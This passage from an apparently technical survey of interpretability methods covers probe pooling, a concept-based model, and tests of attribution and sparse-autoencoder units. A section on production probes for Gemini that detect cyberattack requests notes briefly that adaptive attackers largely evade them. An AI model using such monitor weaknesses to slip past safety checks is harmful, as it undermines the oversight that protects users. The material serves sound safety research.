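Wu and colleagues also tested the method on stories. They averaged activations at sentence ends from 20 stories in which someone goes to a place that serves food, buys something, eats it and reacts. The resulting pattern appeared in new stories with the same plot but not in control stories, though the test used only 18 new stories and 15 controls. In language models, each of these chunks is still a pattern at a single position, which the researcher chooses by marking the end of a word or sentence.

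### Pooling scores from a probe

A probe that labels a whole conversation also has to pool. For a linear probe, averaging the scores of all tokens gives the same result as scoring the average activation. Scoring the tokens first has the advantage that an analyst can see which of them raised the total, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Other probes learn how much weight each token should get:

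$$f = \sum_t w_t\, (v^\top h_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top h_t)}{\sum_{s} \exp(q^\top h_s)}.$$

In attention pooling, training sets both the vector $v$, which scores each token, and the vector $q$, which determines the token's weight. This method falls between taking the mean and taking the maximum. In the 200-token example, let $q^\top h_t$ be 5 at the token that scores 10 and 0 elsewhere, and let the other tokens score 0. The pooled score is then 4.3. In a 2,000-token text it drops to 0.7, because the small weights on the other tokens add up.

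McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six kinds of pooling for probes on Llama-3.3-70B that detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Attention, the mean and a mean weighted by each token's score did best, and the last token did consistently poorly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The maximum did nearly as well as the best methods on one set of medical dialogues, where single words may have been enough.

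*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports the opposite order for probes that detect compliance, measured by AUROC averaged over 20 domains. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Pooling | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over the response | 0.932 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

Most of the mean's disadvantage came from including tokens before the response, and leaving them out closed about four fifths of the gap to the last token. The two studies also built their probes differently. McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe together with its pooling, while the compliance probes used the difference between the two classes' average activations. The best choice can vary by task even within one study. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scores text for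 environmental, social and governance content, found the last token best for the environmental task and the maximum best for the other two.

Long inputs make the choice more important. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where a harmful request may take up a tiny part of the text. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so they changed the pooling instead. Their MultiMax probe has several scoring vectors $v_1$ to $v_H$ and adds up the highest score for each:

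$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_t\; v_k^\top y_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it. Another version computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. Both keep a short signal from fading as the text grows.

MultiMax was more accurate than mean pooling on long prompts. The best probes matched a classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost, and Google has since deployed probes based on this work. But the probes did little to stop attackers who adapt to them. Taking a maximum also makes false positives more likely in longer texts, because more harmless tokens have a chance to score high. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a compromise that averages scores within sliding windows, then averages the windows with more weight on the high-scoring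 ones.

### Building concepts into the model

The methods so far analyse a finished model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs describe a model trained to compute its output from concepts. The model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Just before the unembedding, it replaces each activation with a sum of three parts,

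$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, combines vectors for labeled concepts from a library of more than 33,000. The second combines concepts that the model found without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the unembedding is linear, the logit of any token splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. An analyst can add up a concept's contributions over a phrase or longer passage. However, the split is exact only for the unembedding and doesn't explain why the earlier layers activated a concept.

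The labels apply to chunks of text, about 150 tokens long for web pages. They say that a concept occurs somewhere in the chunk but not where. If $k_{c,t}$ is the model's probability for concept $c$ at token $t$, the probability for the chunk is

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

A single token with a high probability is enough to make the chunk's probability high, but so are many tokens with low probabilities. If each of 150 tokens has a probability of 1%, the chunk's probability is 78%. A correct label for a chunk is therefore weak evidence that the model has located the concept within it.

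Madsen and colleagues argue that this design suits a masked diffusion model better than one that writes from left to right. Concepts often cover several tokens, and a diffusion model predicts several at each step. It can also choose where in a passage to express a concept that an analyst has strengthened. Learning to fill in masked tokens teaches the model to treat the mask as missing information, so attribution methods can use the mask as a baseline. Steerling-8B processes text in blocks, so it can reuse earlier computations much as ordinary language models do.

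But predicting several tokens at once doesn't make them a single unit. The training loss scores each masked token separately, given the same partly masked text. Suppose a two-word gap could equally hold "black hole" or "white dwarf". If the model fills in both words in one step, it may write "black dwarf". It can avoid this by filling in one word first, but then the second word depends on the first, as in left-to-right generation.

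The experiments support the concept module more than they support diffusion. Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion and left-to-right models, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. With more compute, both kinds of model recognised concepts more accurately and relied on them more, and judges found a closer match between concepts' names and the tokens they promote. On this match, the diffusion model Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5. Extrapolating the trend for left-to-right models gives 4.20 at the same size, though no one trained one that large to check.

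Concepts accounted for about 88% of the total size of the logit contributions in Steerling-8B. This figure includes unlabeled concepts, so it overstates how much of the output an analyst can put into words.

The module makes up 4% of the parameters at this size, and in the smaller models it changed the relation between compute and loss only slightly. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Preparing the data took more resources than adding the module, since Guide Labs had to label more than a trillion tokens with concepts. The method also requires training a new model, so it can't explain an existing one.

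## Testing whether an explanation survives a change of unit

Most attribution and feature-learning methods fix a unit first and then report how well they do with it, so a good score may come from the unit as much as from the explanation. To tell these apart, an analyst can change the unit and see which conclusions hold:

1. Write down the four choices: the explained output and its score, the eligible units, the place in the model, and the stretch of generation.
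2. Change only the eligible units, keep everything else fixed, and score the same output again.
3. Repeat the test with units one size smaller and one size larger, such as phrases and paragraphs if the explanation uses sentences.
4. Compare each result with the effect of changing random groups of the same size.
5. Change the claimed unit in a way that should alter the output in a specific direction, and check that it does.

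Step 2 follows a rule from Nguyen. For example, if an explanation attributes the output only to prompt tokens, deleting words from the generated prefix tests a different explanation. Step 3 needs the same attribution method throughout, because the best unit depends on the method. In *Tokengeist*, AttnTrace gets finer control from words than from sentences, while average attention does not, but AttnTrace needs far more model runs when it uses words.

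Step 5 is a stricter test than removal. Removing a sentence can show that it matters. If the analyst changes a name in the sentence and the new name appears in the answer, this also shows what information the model used from it. The equivalent test inside the model is to swap one concept's vector for another's.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The whole group has a large effect, its parts have small ones | The parts carry the same information |
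| The parts have large effects, the whole group a small one | The parts cancel, or removing one of them breaks the text |
| The effect keeps growing with larger units | The influence is spread widely, or the test just removes more text |
| Random groups of the same size do as much | The effect comes from damaging the text |
| The original answer becomes unlikely, but new answers make the same claim | The unit affects the wording and not the claim |
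| Removal has an effect, but a targeted change doesn't have the predicted one | The unit matters, but for a different reason |

### Deletion and insertion tests

In a deletion test, the analyst removes units in order of rank, highest first, and rescores the output after each removal. If $R_m$ is the set of top-ranked units that together contain $m$ tokens, the result is a curve

$$D(m) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x \setminus R_m).$$

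A good ranking makes $D$ rise early. An insertion test starts with all eligible units missing and restores them in the same order. A good ranking then recovers the output's probability early. The area under each curve gives a single number for comparing rankings. When the units are spans, each step removes or restores several tokens at once.

The two tests can give different verdicts on the same units. Trinh and colleagues measure both effects by accuracy on questions, for the top $k$ passages in a context:

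$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{top removed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}.$$

On Llama-3-8B, the passage that TokenShapley ranked highest recovered 46% of the benefit of the full context by itself, but removing it lost only 6%, probably because other passages supplied the same information. The top passage from another method, TracLLM, recovered 50% by itself, and removing it lost 75%. If a passage recovered little by itself but removing it lost a lot, that would suggest the model depends on the passage but can only use it together with others.

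### Matching the amount of text

Removing larger units deletes more text, which usually changes the output more. Suppose that removing the top three sentences, which contain 60 tokens, lowers an answer's log-probability by 5 nats, and removing the top three tokens lowers it by 2. The larger drop doesn't show that the sentence ranking is better, because removing the sentences deletes 20 times as many tokens. The horizontal axis of a deletion curve should therefore show the number of tokens deleted, not the number of units.

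In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) matched the number of tokens when comparing explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. Each pair links the two halves of an input, such as a claim and its evidence. For each $k$, they counted the distinct tokens in the top $k$ span pairs, then took enough top-ranked tokens or token pairs to reach the same number.

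The researchers tested 12 combinations of model, dataset and base method. When they removed the selected text, single tokens changed the most predictions in 7 cases and token pairs in 5, so spans never came first. When they kept only the selected text, spans preserved the most predictions in 7 cases and single tokens in 3. They attribute this difference to words within spans that don't affect the prediction directly but keep the text coherent. Those words use up the token budget in the removal test but help when only the selected text is kept. The matching procedure carries over to text generation, but the ranking may not, because the models were BERT and BART, two small and old classifiers.

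The same bias can arise even when the units appear to be the same size. Some tests keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score $s_i$, which lies between 0 and 1. If one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the test keeps 2.4 of them on average. If another method scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the test keeps 0.6 on average, although the ranking is identical. Huang and Chan (2026) correct for this in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* by replacing $s_i$ with $s_i^\alpha$. They choose $\alpha$ separately for each method so that all methods keep the same expected fraction of the text, then repeat the test for a range of fractions.

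### Comparing with random groups

Removing any text does some damage, so even a size-matched effect needs a baseline. Basu and Chakraborty draw $M$ random sets with as many tokens as the highlighted set and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{M + 1}.$$

In their example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and the explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Keeping only those two words preserves 79% of the score difference between the full review and an empty one. If they preserve more of the difference than 46 of 50 random sets of words, the win rate is 92% and $p$ is about 0.10. Beating all 50 would give $p = 0.02$, so a stronger claim needs more random sets.

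In deletion tests on English text, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method did worse than random. Most of these used gradient methods, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. In another 120 tests on reasoning steps, the raw removal score and the comparison with random steps led to different verdicts 44% of the time. In one case the raw score was 0.95 out of 1, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 19% of the time.

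The random groups used as controls for a span should match its shape as well as its size. Twelve scattered words damage more sentences than one run of twelve, so scattered controls make a span look less important than it is. The controls should also come from the same kind of text. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) points out that deleting the question or part of the system prompt removes the task, while deleting a passage sentence removes evidence. Mixing the two can hide a pattern. Among passage sentences, the size of the disturbance inside one model explained 42.5% of the variance in the size of another model's attributions. When questions and system prompts were included, the share fell to 10.8%.

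### Rescoring the original answer or generating a new one

After removing a unit, an analyst can rescore the original answer or have the model write a new one. Rescoring tests whether the unit made those exact words more likely, while generating a new answer tests whether the model would have said something else without it. Nguyen's rule for spans is to rescore the original text, because a new answer belongs to a different contract.

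The original answer's log-probability and the claim the model makes don't always change together. Suppose an answer's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.40 while another answer's rises from 0.30 to 0.45. The first answer's log-probability drops by only 0.22 nats, but a model that always picks the most likely answer now gives the second answer. Removing a person's title from a document may make the original sentence a hundred times less likely, even though the new answer makes the same claim without the title.

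*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports both the drop in the original answer's average log-probability per token and the similarity in meaning between the original answer and a new one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) generates one text from only the selected sentences and another from everything else, then compares how much of the original content each retains. The difference between the two amounts was below zero for random selections, so an uninformative method can be expected to score below zero too. New answers also vary by chance, so the analyst needs several from the unedited prompt for comparison.

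### A failed axiom and a useful ranking

Instead of removing text, some evaluations check whether a method satisfies a mathematical property, such as completeness for Integrated Gradients. Nguyen measures the violation of completeness as

$$\frac{\sum_t \left|\sum_i A_i^{(t)} - \Delta_t\right|}{\sum_t |\Delta_t|},$$

where $A_i^{(t)}$ is token $i$'s score for target token $t$, and $\Delta_t$ is the change that the scores should add up to.

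OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. Its median violation was 56% with 20 steps along the path from the baseline to the real input, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. The router can switch networks along this path, which makes the output jump, and gradients don't capture the jump. When Nguyen fixed the router's selection to the one it made for the real input, the violation fell steadily from 37% to 17% as the number of steps increased.

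The rankings were still useful. With the router free to switch, they beat random orderings for 91% of target tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test, over 12 positions and five random orderings. The size of the completeness violation correlated only weakly with the advantage over random (−0.26 for deletion, −0.22 for insertion), so completeness is a weak indicator of whether a ranking is useful.

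The property that matters depends on how the analyst uses the scores. To choose which tokens to inspect, the analyst only needs them in the right order. The scores must add up if the analyst sums them to get a sentence score or states that a passage caused 40% of the change. An error of 47% could easily exceed the difference between two sentences. Beating a random ordering is also a weak test, because two very different rankings could both pass it.

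### A wrong name in a summary

Suppose a model summarises a news report and writes "The clinic's director, Maria Keller, opened a new wing". The director is really Anna Weiss. The report contains these sentences, among others:

- "Maria Keller founded the clinic in 1998."
- "On Monday, Keller welcomed visitors, thanked her staff and led a tour."
- "Anna Weiss has been director since 2019."

The analyst wants to explain the output "Maria Keller", holding the words before it fixed and attributing the output only to text in the report. The model gives the name a probability of 0.60. (All the numbers in this case are made up.) When the analyst removes one token at a time, removing "Maria" lowers the name's log-probability the most, by 3.0 nats. When the analyst removes one sentence at a time, removing the sentence about Monday lowers it the most, by 4.6 nats, compared with 3.4 for the sentence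 about the founding. The two explanations therefore point to different sentences.

In the sentence about Monday, removing any single token lowers the score by at most 0.5. Removing "welcomed visitors" lowers it by 0.4, "thanked her staff" by 1.2 and "led a tour" by 1.1. These drops add up to 2.7, but removing the whole sentence lowers the score by 4.6, so the phrases partly substitute for each other, because each suggests that Keller runs the clinic. Removing the whole paragraph lowers the score by 4.7, so the other sentences add almost nothing.

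"Maria" has a larger effect than any of 50 random tokens, and the sentence about Monday has a larger effect than any of 50 random runs of the same length. Both effects are therefore real, and rescoring alone can't explain the disagreement.

**New answers.** The analyst now has the model continue 100 times from "The clinic's director,".

| Change to the report | Probability of "Maria Keller" | Continuations naming Keller | Continuations naming Weiss |
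|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 62 | 38 |
| Remove "Maria" | 0.03 | 61 | 39 |
| Remove the sentence about Monday | 0.006 | 1 | 99 |

Without "Maria", the model makes the same mistake but usually writes just "Keller". Without the sentence about Monday, it almost always names the right person.

If the analyst changes "Maria" to "Clara", the model writes "Clara Keller". If the analyst rewrites the second sentence so that Keller attends as a guest, the model writes "Anna Weiss". The token explanation therefore supports the claim that the model copied the first name from the sentence about the founding. The sentence explanation supports the claim that the description of Monday led the model to take Keller for the director, and this is the claim that helps to fix the error.

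An insertion test could have hidden this. If the analyst restores only the sentence about the founding, "Maria Keller" is the only name in the report, so the model will probably use it. That sentence then seems enough to cause the mistake, even though it isn't enough in the full report.

### Testing features as units

Tests of features inside a model need random controls too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These scored about as well as fully trained ones on how well descriptions predict where features fire (0.87 against 0.90), on probing for known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the units the model uses.

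One of the controls, however, was not purely random. It let each feature's direction move until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8. A direction that has moved that far can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the start, so the autoencoder could still learn a good deal. A test on artificial data with 3,200 known features avoids this problem. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

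Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from what a unit has to do in an explanation. They define an atomic interpretable unit as one that receives credit directly, without further division, and that a person can understand. Tokens often fail this test. In an argument that Socrates is mortal because he is human, credit on "Socrates" could reflect the name, its role as the subject, its place in the logical pattern or even its capital letter. A good set of units should meet five criteria:

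- Each unit stands for one concept.
- No two units stand for the same concept.
- Every concept has a unit.
- No unit goes unused.
- Only a few units are active on any input.

Earlier tests of the first two criteria usually gave every feature equal weight. Zhang and Wang instead group features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation on an input. In the median autoencoder, which has thousands of features, the ten that fire most often account for 7.8% of the total activation. To check whether a feature stands for one concept, they have a language model read the feature's description and rank three texts by how strongly they should activate it. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

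Across more than 600 autoencoders, the rankings were right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and wasn't significant for two of the seven architectures. But dominant features also did worse on artificial data with known concepts, where no language model acted as judge.

Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median autoencoder, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times the average number of redundant partners.

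Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for redundant features that fire in different contexts. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only 7 times together. Adding either direction where neither feature was active raised the logit of the same target word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. If analysts treat such features as separate units, the credit they assign to one concept depends on which context occurred. Grouping features with nearly identical directions and repeating the tests on the group would reveal this dependence.

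The five criteria apply only after someone has chosen a set of concepts at some level of detail. They can't be used to decide whether "black hole" should be one unit or two, and they don't specify which tokens a concept covers.

### Scoring the span as well as the concept

In condensation, a mathematical theory Eisenstat proposed in 2025, each concept includes a scope, which is the set of tokens the concept is about. The concepts whose scopes include a token must together contain enough information to reconstruct it. Answering a question about a group of tokens requires reading every concept whose scope overlaps the group. The score counts the bits read, so it penalises reading the same information twice.

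For example, a fair coin toss picks the topic, animals or tools. Three more tosses then pick three words, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic is one bit, and each word adds one more. The table gives the number of bits read for each question.

| Question | Bits needed | Topic filed under all three words | Each word stored whole | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 |
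|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

In the last column, word 1 can't use the shared topic, so it has to store its own copy. Answering any question about word 1 and another word then uses two copies of the topic.

Ablation could lead an analyst to this wrong scope. A left-to-right model can't infer the topic until it has read the first word, so removing the topic from its activations affects its predictions only for words 2 and 3, even though the topic applies to all three. The tokens a concept applies to can differ from the tokens whose predictions it affects, so an explanation should state which span it means.

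This is still a toy demonstration. The theory defines a good set of concepts but gives no procedure for finding one, and $n$ tokens have $2^n - 1$ possible scopes. Early experiments with tiny models and GPT-2 small assigned scopes by measuring which positions each feature correlated with. These experiments did not test the theory's main claim, that any two sets of concepts with good enough scores will largely agree.
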